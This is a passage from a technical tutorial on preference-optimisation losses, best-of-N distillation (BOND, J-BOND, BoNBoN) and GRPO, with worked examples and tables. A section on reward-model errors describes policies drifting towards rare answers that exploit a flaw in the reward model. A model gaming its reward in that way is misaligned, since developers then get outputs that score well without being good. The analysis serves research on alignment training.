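The link affects the result as much as the divergence does. If the Hellinger loss used g(r) = 1 − e^(−r/2) instead of the published 1 − e^(−r), its best reward would be log R and it would have the same optimum as the KL group.

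### Probabilities must sum to 1

The proof of this formula assumes that the policy can give every answer its best reward exactly, which no policy can do in the example. A reward of log R at β = 1 would require probabilities of 1.8, 0.3, 0.41 and 0.02, which add up to 2.53. Haldar and colleagues rescale such numbers to sum to 1, which lowers all the rewards by the same amount. But most of these losses depend on the rewards themselves, not just on the differences between them, so the rescaled policy no longer minimises the loss.

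The true minimum follows from minimising each loss over policies whose probabilities sum to 1. With the published links and β = 1, it is:

| Divergence | A | B | C | D | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.429 | 0.158 | 0.385 | 0.028 | 0.59 |
| Reverse KL | 0.461 | 0.164 | 0.352 | 0.022 | 0.63 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.486 | 0.164 | 0.330 | 0.020 | 0.65 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.392 | 0.140 | 0.406 | 0.062 | 0.53 |
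| Total variation | 0.732 | 0.268 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pearson χ² | 0.575 | 0.168 | 0.227 | 0.031 | 0.74 |

The objectives in the KL group no longer share an optimum, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and the total probability they give to correct answers is well below the 0.83 from the formula. Pearson no longer puts all the probability on A, because a reward of 16 would need a probability far above 1. The gap is large here partly because the preferred and rejected answers include everything the policy can write. In real training, answers outside the dataset can gain or lose probability to keep the total at 1, so the rewards of answers in the dataset can be set more freely.

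KLDO's logarithm solves the problem for a single prompt. Adding a constant to every reward lowers the loss's first term and raises its second by the same amount, so the loss doesn't change. City University of Hong Kong's *Neural Estimation via DV bound* gives the corresponding result for the underlying formula, where the best score is the log of the ratio plus any constant. The rescaled policy, with A at 0.711, is therefore a true minimum of the KLDO loss. With many prompts, the logarithm solves the problem only partly, because the average inside it covers all the prompts and they must share one constant.

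Higuchi and Suzuki avoid the difficulty by choosing a different score. They assume that the reference policy is a mixture of preferred and rejected answers, π_ref = t·p₊ + (1 − t)·p₋, where t is the share of its answers that people would prefer. The ratio p₋/p₊ then equals

( π_ref/p₊ − t ) / (1 − t)

Higuchi and Suzuki replace p₊ with π and fit this expression to the two sets of samples. The optimum is π = p₊ for every suitable convex function, and it needs no rescaling because p₊ is already a probability distribution. In the example, the assumption holds exactly with t = ½, because each starting probability is the average of the two columns beside it. The best policy is therefore the preferred column, with 0.36 for A and 0.45 for C. This target is more conservative than those of the KL group, and C remains the most likely answer. Higuchi and Suzuki also add a KL penalty towards the reference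 policy, because the loss alone leads to catastrophic forgetting. This penalty shifts the optimum away from p₊.

The assumption that t is the same for every prompt is less realistic, because a model may answer nine in ten easy questions well but only one in ten hard ones.

### Different weights during training

The loss also determines how strongly each answer changes the policy. The derivative of g(r̂) is the weight on raising the probability of a preferred answer, and the derivative of f\*(g(r̂)) is the weight on lowering the probability of a rejected one. The table shows both weights at the start of training, when all rewards are zero, and later, when the preferred answer has a reward of 2 and the rejected one has a reward of −2.

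| Divergence | Preferred, start | Rejected, start | Preferred, later | Rejected, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Total variation | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pearson χ² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the general KL loss, the push on preferred answers stays constant, while the penalty on rejected answers fades as they become unlikely. With reverse KL, the push on preferred answers weakens as they become more likely, but the penalty on rejected answers stays the same however unlikely they become. With the Pearson loss, the penalty falls to zero when a rejected answer's reward reaches −2. Below that it changes sign, so training raises the reward again.

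The ratio of the two weights affects likelihood displacement. In the earlier example with gradients of lengths 1 and 2, the preferred answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely only when the ratio was between 1.2 and 3.3. With KL, the ratio starts inside that range, at 2.7, but later reaches 20, where both answers become more likely. With reverse KL, it starts at 1 and falls to 0.14, so both answers become less likely throughout. If the answers' gradients were less similar, reverse KL would widen the gap between them without making the preferred answer less likely.

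Losses with the same theoretical optimum trained differently when Haldar and colleagues compared all six on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The correlation between the model's ranking of answers and the correct ranking rose from 0.031 before training to 0.165 with reverse KL, 0.104 with Jensen-Shannon and 0.093 with KL. The standard errors were below 0.004, so random variation across the five runs is unlikely to explain the differences. The initial weights don't explain the order either, since reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon both start with equal weights on preferred and rejected answers.

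### From pairs to ranked lists

The same experiment used lists of five ranked answers. Haldar, Xing and Song build one preferred and one rejected distribution from the whole list and put them into the general loss, instead of training separately on each of the list's ten pairs. They call this method f-RPO.

For a list of k answers, with rank 1 the best:

1. Choose a rank i between 1 and k − 1, with probability proportional to k − i. The answer at this rank goes in the preferred collection.
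2. Choose a lower-placed rank j, with probability proportional to j − i. The answer at that rank goes in the rejected collection.

In practice the loss averages over all these choices. With five answers, the two collections have this composition:

| Rank | Share of preferred | Share of rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.54 |

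The middle answer appears as both preferred and rejected, but somewhat more often as preferred. With only two answers, the method reduces to the loss for preferred and rejected pairs.

Other weights are possible, but they must favour the better ranks. If B_i is the share of rank i among preferred answers and A_i is its share among rejected ones, the weights must satisfy B_i · A_j ≥ B_j · A_i whenever rank i is better than rank j. The weights in the table do, because the preferred share falls and the rejected share rises from each rank to the next worse one. This condition ensures that a better answer never has a lower R, and therefore never has a lower best reward.

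A higher reward doesn't guarantee a higher probability, because the reference policy may have strongly favoured the worse answer. For two neighbouring answers in the ranking, let Δ be the difference between their best rewards and b the log of the worse answer's reference probability divided by the better one's. If b is positive, the policy in the formula puts them in the right order only when

β ≤ Δ / b

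In the example, B should be above C, but the starting policy gives C five times B's probability, so b = log 5 = 1.61. For the KL group, Δ = log 3 − log 0.82 = 1.30, so β must be at most 0.81 to put B above C. C is therefore still ahead in the formula's results at β = 1. At β = 0.5 the order is right, with probabilities of 0.052 for B and 0.019 for C, but A then gets a probability of 0.93. The limit on β for Hellinger is 0.40, since its reward differences are half as large.

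The condition is much harder to meet for whole texts. A long answer and a short one can easily differ by 50 or more in log-likelihood. With Δ = 1.30 and b = 50, β would have to be below 0.03, but Haldar and colleagues trained with 0.1. The condition must also hold for every prompt at once. Haldar and colleagues measured ranking by the average log-likelihood per token, which removes most of the effect of length, so they tested something different from what the theorem states.

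Their data also violate the theory's assumption that all the answers in a list are independent samples from one distribution. The five answers came from models of different strengths, including two differently configured copies of one model. The weakest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote the lowest-ranked answer for 80% of the prompts before filtering. R therefore partly measures which model wrote a text, and a policy can raise R by avoiding the weak model's style.

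### Answers found on only one side

The ratio R is finite and above zero only for answers that can appear in both collections. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) extends the variational form to answers that occur only among the preferred ones. The best score for these answers is the limit of f(t)/t as t grows, and the published links turn that limit into an infinite reward for all six divergences. An answer found only among the rejected ones has a best reward of −∞, except with Pearson, where it is −2. Dividing an infinite reward by β leaves it infinite, so β has no effect. The paper uses this deliberately in a reinforcement method that separates answers with above-average rewards from those with below-average rewards.

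Safety data can have the same property. Haldar, Wang and colleagues recommend datasets in which one answer complies and the other refuses, because training on them separates a model's internal representations of safe and harmful prompts more strongly. For a harmful prompt, every preferred answer is a refusal and every rejected answer complies. The two sets of answers don't overlap, so total variation is at its maximum of 1 and KL is infinite. The best reward is also infinite for every refusal, whether helpful or curt, so the theory does not determine which refusals the policy should favour.

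Even when the distributions of preferred and rejected answers overlap, the samples in a finite dataset usually don't, because two long answers are almost never identical. The theory assumes a model with unlimited capacity, which could memorise which collection each answer belongs to and keep lowering most of these losses by pushing the rewards further apart. Those losses then lack the finite optimum that the formula describes. Useful values of R can come only from the network generalising across similar answers, which the formula leaves out.

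So how far the rewards move depends on when training stops. In the experiments with ranked lists, each model was trained for one pass over 1,675 prompts, which took about 105 updates.

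## The best-of-N distribution as a training target

Best-of-N sampling improves a model's answers without training it. The model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Developers can switch to a new reward model immediately, as *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes, but every reply takes about N times as much compute to produce. In 2024, three groups tried to avoid this extra compute by training a model to give the answers best-of-N would select, but in a single try. All three targeted the same distribution but used the rejected answers differently.

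### The probability of winning

Write p≤(y) for the probability that a sample from π_ref ranks at or below answer y, and p<(y) for the probability that it ranks strictly below. All N samples rank at or below y with probability p≤(y)ᴺ. With probability p<(y)ᴺ they all rank strictly below it, in which case y is not among them. So y wins with probability

π_BoN(y) = p≤(y)ᴺ − p<(y)ᴺ

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, derived the distribution this way. Factoring the difference gives the equivalent formula that Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, proved:

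π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) · p≤(y)ᴺ⁻¹ · Σ ( p<(y)/p≤(y) )ⁱ⁻¹, with i running from 1 to N

The probability p≤(y) is the answer's quantile, and raising it to the power N − 1 makes low-ranked answers rare. The sum corrects for drawing the same answer more than once. It equals 1 for the worst answer and is close to N for most long texts, because a model rarely generates the same long text twice. If different answers have the same reward, the formula still holds under any fixed ordering of them.

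In the four-answer example, with A ranked best and D worst:

| Answer | Start | Quantile p≤ | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.590 | 0.972 |
| B (correct) | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.170 | 0.025 |
| C (wrong but plausible) | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.239 | 0.003 |
| D (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The best-of-2 column is the preferred collection from the example on divergence losses. As N grows, B's probability rises at first and then shifts almost entirely to A, even though B is correct.

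Many papers gave the KL divergence of the best-of-N distribution from π_ref as log N − (N−1)/N. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is only an upper bound. In the example, the true divergence is 0.16 for N = 2, against a bound of 0.19, and 0.54 for N = 4, against a bound of 0.64. For N = 16 the bound is 1.84, which is larger than the divergence of a policy that always answers A (1.61). The gap is much smaller for long texts, because each text has a tiny probability.

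### A reward that depends only on rank

The best-of-N distribution has the exponential form of the KL-regularised optimum if β = 1/(N−1) and the reward is

r(y) = log p≤(y) + (1/(N−1)) · log Σ ( p<(y)/p≤(y) )ⁱ⁻¹

For long texts, the second term is nearly the same for every answer, so the reward is effectively the logarithm of the quantile. Choosing N then amounts to choosing how far the policy may move from the reference.

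The logarithm makes avoiding bad answers more valuable than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1% quantile to the 11% quantile raises the reward by 2.40, while moving from 90% to 100% raises it by 0.11. In the example, the log quantiles of A, B, C and D are 0, −0.22, −0.36 and −1.61, so replacing D with C raises the reward more than three times as much as replacing C with A.

Best-of-N depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so doubling every score or stretching the top of the scale changes nothing. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, argue that this suits preference data, which record which of two answers is better but not by how much. They therefore measure success by the win rate, the chance that an answer from the new policy ranks at least as high as one from the reference policy. The policy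 with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence from the reference is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(c · p≤(y)), where c is a constant and p≤(y) is the quantile of y under the reference policy. Best-of-N uses a power of the quantile instead of an exponential, but its win rate is almost the same. For N = 8, best-of-N has a win rate of 8/9, or 88.9%, and their formulas give 89.0% for the best policy with the same divergence.

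Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the raw score, so its optimum generally differs from the best-of-N distribution. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the two become close for very long texts if the model draws every token independently from one fixed distribution and the reward is a sum of separate scores for the tokens. Under these strong assumptions, best-of-N with N = exp(Δ) earns asymptotically the same reward as the regularised optimum with a KL budget of Δ. A budget of 10 would therefore take about 22,000 samples per prompt. Real models choose each token based on the earlier ones, so the theorem explains why best-of-N can compete with reinforcement learning but doesn't guarantee that it will.

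*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives a similar approximation, also under strong assumptions, in which best-of-N acts as a tilt by the raw reward, with β shrinking roughly as 1/√(2 log N). The tilt toward high raw reward therefore strengthens slowly with N, even though β for the log-quantile reward falls faster, as 1/(N−1).

### The divergence decides what happens to the losers

A training method has to measure how far the policy is from π_BoN, and the choice of measure determines whether the model learns directly from low-ranked answers.

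Minimising forward KL, KL(π_BoN ‖ π), amounts to fine-tuning on samples from the best-of-N distribution. Each sample is the best of N answers drawn from the reference policy. This is positive-only training, as in RAFT, and the other N − 1 answers are used only to identify the best one.

Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), averages over the policy's own answers. Sessa and colleagues show that its gradient is, up to a constant factor, the REINFORCE gradient for the log-quantile reward with a KL penalty. REINFORCE usually subtracts a baseline from the return, which gives answers with below-average returns a negative weight, so training lowers their probabilities.

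Jeffreys divergence is a weighted average of the two:

J(π, π_BoN) = (1 − α) · KL(π_BoN ‖ π) + α · KL(π ‖ π_BoN)

All three are zero only when the policy matches the target, but their first steps move the policy in different directions. The table gives the expected change in each logit, divided by the step size, for the first small step towards best-of-2 in the example.

| Answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jeffreys, α = 0.5 |
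|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| B (correct) | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| C (wrong but plausible) | −0.05 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| D (wrong) | −0.16 | −0.28 | −0.22 |

Fine-tuning on the winners also lowers D's logit on average, because D wins less often than the model produces it. Minimizing reverse KL lowers D's logit much more but at first raises C's, because C's log-quantile reward is much higher than D's. The rise in C's logit reverses as training approaches the target.

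### BOND and J-BOND

Sessa and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained with Jeffreys divergence and called the method BOND, for best-of-N distillation. They first tested it on XSum, a news summarisation task, with one T5 model as the policy and another as the reward model. To estimate a summary's quantile, they drew 16 summaries from the reference policy for the same prompt and counted how many scored no higher than it did.

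With N = 8, they compared forward KL alone, reverse KL alone and an equal mixture. The mixture brought the policy close to the target by both measures, whereas each pure method did well mainly on the measure it was trained to minimize. The mixture also raised the average log quantile about as much as reverse KL did, while forward KL, the positive-only method, raised it less. The pattern was the same with N = 4 and N = 16. This is fairly direct evidence that learning from low-ranked answers helps, since the target, model and reward were the same throughout. However, the reverse-KL runs also trained on fresh samples from the current policy, while the forward-KL runs used winners drawn from the reference model, so penalizing low-ranked answers may not explain the whole difference.

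When N is large, producing each winner takes many samples. Iterative BOND reaches a large N in small steps, because taking the best of N from a policy that already gives best-of-N answers is the same as taking the best of N² from the original. In the example, applying best-of-2 twice gives exactly the best-of-4 column. The policy first learns the best-of-2 distribution of a copy of itself, called the anchor. The improved policy then becomes the new anchor, and the process repeats. Ten perfect rounds would give best-of-1,024. On XSum, rewards kept rising with the iterative method but levelled off when N was fixed, and the trade-off between reward and KL was about the same for both.

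J-BOND is the version meant for practical use. At each step and for each prompt:

1. Draw one answer from the policy and two from the anchor.
2. Fine-tune on the better of the anchor's two answers, which is the forward part.
3. Give the policy's answer a reward of −log 16 ≈ −2.77 if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise.
4. Subtract the log of the policy's probability for its answer divided by the anchor's, then apply REINFORCE, which is the reverse part.
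5. Move the anchor's parameters a small fraction η of the way towards the policy's.

Two samples are too few to estimate a quantile, and the unusual reward gets around this. A median answer scores below both anchor samples a quarter of the time, and a quarter of −log 16 is −log 2, its true log quantile. For the other quantiles the match is approximate. In the example, while policy and anchor are still equal:

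| Answer | Log quantile | Average J-BOND reward |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| B (correct) | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| C (wrong but plausible) | −0.36 | −0.25 |
| D (wrong) | −1.61 | −1.77 |

J-BOND's reward only penalizes failures, and the fine-tuning term supplies most of the preference for good answers. Sessa and colleagues saw no gain from also rewarding answers that scored between the two anchor samples. The penalty is at most 2.77, while the true log quantile has no lower limit, so J-BOND penalizes the very worst answers less than its target would require.

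The experiments applied J-BOND to Gemma, Google's family of open models, at 2 and 7 billion parameters. Moving the anchor 2% of the way towards the current policy at every step produced the same reward as replacing it every 50 steps, with a clearly lower KL divergence from the reference. J-BOND also reached a higher reward for a given divergence than REINFORCE on the raw reward, which was run at four regularisation strengths from 0.001 to 1. The comparison with REINFORCE shows that J-BOND can beat another method that penalises bad samples, but the baselines did not include positive-only training. The rewards also come from a reward model of the kind the training optimises, so they can't be used to tell whether the policy had begun to exploit that model's errors. Google used J-BOND for the Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1 models of 2024.

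### Reverse KL alone

Amini and colleagues chose pure reverse KL and optimised it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They call the method variational best-of-N. It maximises

E[ log π_BoN(y) ] + H(π), with y sampled from π

where H is entropy. A simpler lower bound on this objective is

(N − 1) · E[ log p<(y) ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and training on the bound worked about as well. N is only a number in the formula, so raising it requires no extra samples, whereas fine-tuning on winners needs N answers for each training example.

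In their first experiment, a small GPT-2 model continued the openings of film reviews, and a classifier rewarded positive sentiment. They ran each method about 32 times at different strengths and identified the runs on the Pareto front, meaning those that no other run beat on both measures.

| Method | Share of front, win rate against KL | Share of front, reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-N | 50% | 50% |
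| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO on the raw reward | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Fine-tuning on the best-of-N winners did so badly that it was left out of the main comparison. With N from 10 to 600, it moved the model too far from the reference for the reward it gained. The best-of-N distribution's KL divergence from the reference is at most 5.4 for N = 600, so any run that drifted further had missed the target. The model may have drifted because it memorised the winners' exact wording, but the experiment doesn't test this.

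The second experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger, separate reward model to evaluate the summaries. Variational best-of-N did clearly better than PPO at low sampling temperatures (0.25 and 0.5), which favour the most likely tokens, and about equally well at higher temperatures. Actual best-of-N sampling still did better than every trained model. Variational best-of-N used N = 100, and PPO used β = 0.05. Because the first method's reward is a log quantile and PPO's is a raw score, these settings may not allow the same distance from the reference model, which could explain some of PPO's deficit.

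### Training on the best and the worst of N

BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, keeps the lowest-ranked of the N answers as well as the winner. One part of its loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the winner w. The other part is a squared error on the gap between w and the worst answer l:

( log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) − m )²

The margin m follows from the target. For long texts, log(π_BoN/π_ref) is about log N plus N − 1 times the log quantile. The average log quantile is −1/N for the best of N samples and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) for the worst, so the average gap is

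m = (N − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1))

The target gap m is 1 for N = 2 and 18.2 for N = 8. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers widens, whereas training here narrows the gap once it exceeds m.

The margin is correct on average but not for individual pairs. In the best-of-2 target, the gap should be 0.69 between A and C and 2.20 between A and D, but the loss pulls both towards 1. The term therefore separates a good answer too much from a plausible mistake and too little from a silly one. The fine-tuning term can partly correct this because its optimum is the full best-of-N distribution.

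Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues with N = 8, using average response length to detect unintended changes. Best-of-N sampling itself had a high win rate with little change in length. BoNBoN came closer to this result than the other training methods, which changed length much more when they reached the same win rate.

BoNBoN did poorly in the film-review experiment, and on the Reddit summaries it was competitive only at low temperatures. Amini and colleagues' description of BoNBoN gives the reciprocal of the margin, which for N = 8 would be 0.055 instead of 18.2. If their code also used the reciprocal, the loss targeted almost no separation between the best and worst samples, which could explain the weak results. So the two papers don't settle how much the worst-of-N sample adds to fine-tuning on best-of-N samples.

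### What followed

The November 2026 tutorial *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* lists two directions of work after BOND. One aims to reach the end point of iterative BOND with less compute, and the other trains the model to perform well when best-of-N is applied at inference.

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, considered the computation required by iterative BOND prohibitive and proposed WIND, which needs less. They connected iterative BOND with self-play, in which a policy improves by competing against itself. The reward for an answer is its win rate against the current policy, so the reward changes as the policy improves. WIND solves directly for the policy at which this process settles, instead of distilling one best-of-N policy after another.

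*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) draws n answers and selects answer i with probability proportional to exp(r(yᵢ)/λ), instead of always taking the top one. A temperature λ near zero gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very large λ gives the reference policy. As n grows, the distribution of selected answers approaches the optimum for the raw reward with β = λ.

With a reward of 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D, and λ = 1, the chance of a correct answer is 0.40 for two samples, 0.46 for four and 0.50 for eight. As n grows, it approaches 0.54, the value for β = 1 in the background section. The paper proves that the KL divergence from the limiting distribution falls at least as fast as 1/n and argues that no faster rate is possible in general. In this example, though, the divergence falls by a factor of about four each time n doubles, from 0.040 to 0.011 to 0.003.

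The paper also shows that the near-optimality of best-of-N depends on having many possible answers. One example has only three answers, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Ordinary best-of-N earned clearly less reward than the maximum possible at the same KL divergence until n reached about 50. Soft best-of-N came close to the optimum because developers can adjust both n and λ.

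### Training for the best of k attempts

The goal of distillation is to make one answer as good as the best of N. If developers will draw several answers anyway, for example because unit tests can select a working program, they can instead train the model to make the best of those answers as good as possible. This objective, max@k, is the expected highest reward among k samples, and it equals pass@k when rewards are 0 or 1.

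If p is the model's success probability on a problem, the slope of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 8, the slope is 7.5 at p = 0.01, 0.66 at p = 0.3 and less than one millionth at p = 0.9. Training therefore gives far more weight to problems the model seldom solves than to those it usually solves, which get almost none.

In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) estimate the max@k gradient from n samples by considering every subset of size k. A sample's new reward is the sum of the highest rewards in each subset that contains it, divided by the total number of subsets. For example, if four programs pass 0%, 20%, 60% and 100% of their tests and k = 2, their new rewards are 0.30, 0.30, 0.37 and 0.50. Subtracting the mean gives the best program a positive weight, the 60% program a weight of zero, and the two worst equal penalties. With the ordinary rewards,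 the 60% program would have a positive weight and the worst program a larger penalty than the second worst. Training for max@k therefore penalizes failed attempts less, since they matter little when another attempt succeeds.

After the first update on a batch, its samples are off-policy. An exact correction would take too much computation because it multiplies the probability ratios of all the samples in each subset. Bagirov and colleagues assume that the ratios are close to 1 and keep only the first-order terms.

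They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 2,490 programming problems, with eight samples per problem and the share of tests passed as the reward.

| Test | max@128 before | max@128 after | max@1 before | max@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 0.710 | 0.718 | 0.317 | 0.370 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.598 | 0.616 | 0.266 | 0.338 |
| LiveBench | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.158 | 0.184 |
| CodeForces | 0.226 | 0.255 | 0.061 | 0.080 |
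| MBPP | 0.619 | 0.710 | 0.070 | 0.146 |

The method had the best max@128 on every test except LiveBench, where a variant without the off-policy correction scored 0.280. Its advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is modest. With the same number of updates per batch, ordinary training reached a max@128 of 0.701 on CodeContests and 0.608 on LiveCodeBench. Four passes through the data instead of one raised its LiveCodeBench score to 0.627, above the new method's 0.616. Ordinary training also had a higher max@1 on CodeContests, 0.401 against 0.370.

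### Errors in the quantile

Quantile estimates are least reliable where errors in them change the target most. C's true quantile is 0.7, and an estimate from 16 samples has a standard error of 0.11. When N = 2, C gets 1.4 times as much weight if the estimate is one standard error too high as it does if the estimate is one standard error too low. That ratio rises to 10 when N = 8 and about 140 when N = 16. An answer that outscores only 5% of samples has a 44% chance of beating none of the 16, in which case its estimated log quantile is minus infinity. Amini and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to their estimates for the summaries, and J-BOND's fixed penalty avoids infinite values.

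Amini and colleagues also tested how many samples are needed to estimate the reward distribution. On 5,000 prompts, they compared estimates from M samples with estimates from 600. The difference was statistically significant for 6.1% of prompts with M = 5, 1.1% with M = 100 and none with M = 250. The low figure for M = 5 is weak evidence that five samples are enough, because a test on five points can detect only very large differences. The training results are more informative. Rewards and win rates generally rose with M, but 32 samples per prompt already gave competitive results for N = 10. Sessa and colleagues also trained a model to predict quantiles from the prompt and answer, using one reference sample per prompt, and it worked about as well as counting.

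### Errors in the reward model

The reward model's ranking limits how good a best-of-N policy can be. If the reward model mistakenly ranked C first, followed by A, B and D, the probability of a correct answer would fall from 0.30 to 0.21 with best-of-2 and to 0.06 with best-of-4.

Rare reward model errors matter more as N grows. Suppose one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw in the reward model and always gets the top score. Best-of-16 returns such an answer 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,024 does so 64% of the time. Iterative BOND would reach that 64% rate after ten rounds of perfect distillation. Because it has no fixed N, developers must decide when to stop.

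The log-quantile reward gives some protection against extreme scores. If the exploit scored 20 while ordinary answers scored around 0, the optimum for the raw reward with β = 1 would produce the exploit almost every time. Best-of-16 would still produce it 1.6% of the time, because the exploit would rank the same if it scored 2. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that ignoring the scale and concentrating on bad answers makes their reward more robust to exploitation, but they did not test this with a reward model known to be faulty.

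### When answers are only right or wrong

A checker that returns only 1 or 0 can't rank correct answers against each other, or wrong answers against each other, so the quantile adds no information about quality. If best-of-N breaks ties at random, the probability of a correct answer is the starting policy's pass@N. In the example, best-of-4 gives almost exactly the β = 0.5 column of the table in the background section, and as N grows, the best-of-N distribution approaches the target of positive-only training.

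The best-of-N target changes how strongly training favours correct answers on different prompts. Best-of-4 corresponds to β = 0.5 at a 30% success rate, but to β = 0.71 at 1% and β = 0.14 at 90%, so it multiplies the odds of success most on easy prompts. On hard prompts, J-BOND's penalty nearly disappears, because at a 1% success rate a wrong answer scores below both anchor samples only once in 10,000 attempts.

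If a fixed tie-breaking order always ranked one correct answer, A, above another, B, training would keep moving probability from B to A, and for large N almost all of it would end up on A. Random tie-breaking avoids this, but the log-quantile formula then has to treat all correct answers as one group and all wrong answers as another.

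## Learning from a model's own correct and incorrect answers: GRPO, NFT and f-GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has become a standard way to train models on mathematics. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt, raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. To score the answers, it needs only a checker that returns 1 or 0. Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) is derived from supervised learning but makes nearly the same update. The f-GRPO method treats the answers above and below the average as two distributions and trains on a divergence between them.

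### The GRPO objective

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward the policy will earn on a prompt. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward of a group of G answers to the same prompt. The answers come from π_old, the policy at the start of the batch, and each one has an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

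Training then maximises

(1/G) Σ min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with ρ_i = π(y_i)/π_old(y_i)

If ρ_i falls outside the interval, the clip function sets it to the nearest endpoint. In practice, each token has its own ratio, and all tokens in an answer share that answer's advantage.

When rewards are 1 or 0, the advantages depend only on p, the share of correct answers in the group. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes them as √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for an incorrect one.

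| Share correct | Weight on a correct answer | Weight on an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +3.00 | −0.33 |
| 0.3 (the example) | +1.53 | −0.65 |
| 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | +0.33 | −3.00 |

A rare correct answer to a hard prompt therefore has a large weight, as does a rare incorrect answer to an easy one. The weights on the correct and incorrect answers in a group always sum to zero.

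Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation increases the relative weight of prompts whose answers vary little in correctness. With the division, the correct answers to a prompt with a 10% success rate have 60% as much total weight as those to a prompt with a 50% rate, compared with 36% without it. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out.

A baseline does not change the expected gradient, so for a given prompt, the first update on a batch has the same expected direction as positive-only training. In the four-answer example, the expected GRPO update changes the logits of A, B, C and D by +0.31, +0.15, −0.33 and −0.13. One step of size 1 raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.30 to 0.42.

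The clip matters from the second update onwards, once the policy has moved away from π_old. With ε = 0.2, answer A stops contributing when its probability rises above 0.24, and C stops when its probability falls below 0.40. The limit works in only one direction, so C keeps its full penalty if it becomes more likely.

### Groups that are all right or all wrong

If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The prompt then contributes to the gradient only through the KL penalty. In the example, this happens to 25% of groups of four and 6% of groups of eight.

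The share of groups that have no effect on training grows as a model improves. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 counting puzzles of mixed difficulty, with eight answers per group. Between 26% and 29% of groups had no effect during the opening 25 steps, but by the final 25 steps the figure was between 61% and 70%. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, samples extra prompts and drops the groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, so that every group in the batch contributes.

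### NFT: the old policy as a mixture

*Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces NFT, a supervised learning method that also uses the incorrect answers. It starts from the fact that the old policy is a mixture of π₊, the old policy restricted to correct answers, and π₋, the old policy restricted to incorrect ones.

| Answer | Old policy | π₊ | π₋ |
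|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.20 | 0.667 | 0 |
| B (correct) | 0.10 | 0.333 | 0 |
| C (wrong but plausible) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.714 |
| D (wrong) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.286 |

With success rate p,

π_old = p · π₊ + (1 − p) · π₋

For answer C, this is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.714 = 0.5. The goal of training is a policy π equal to π₊. Putting π in place of π₊ and solving for the other part gives an implicit negative policy:

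( π_old − p · π ) / (1 − p)

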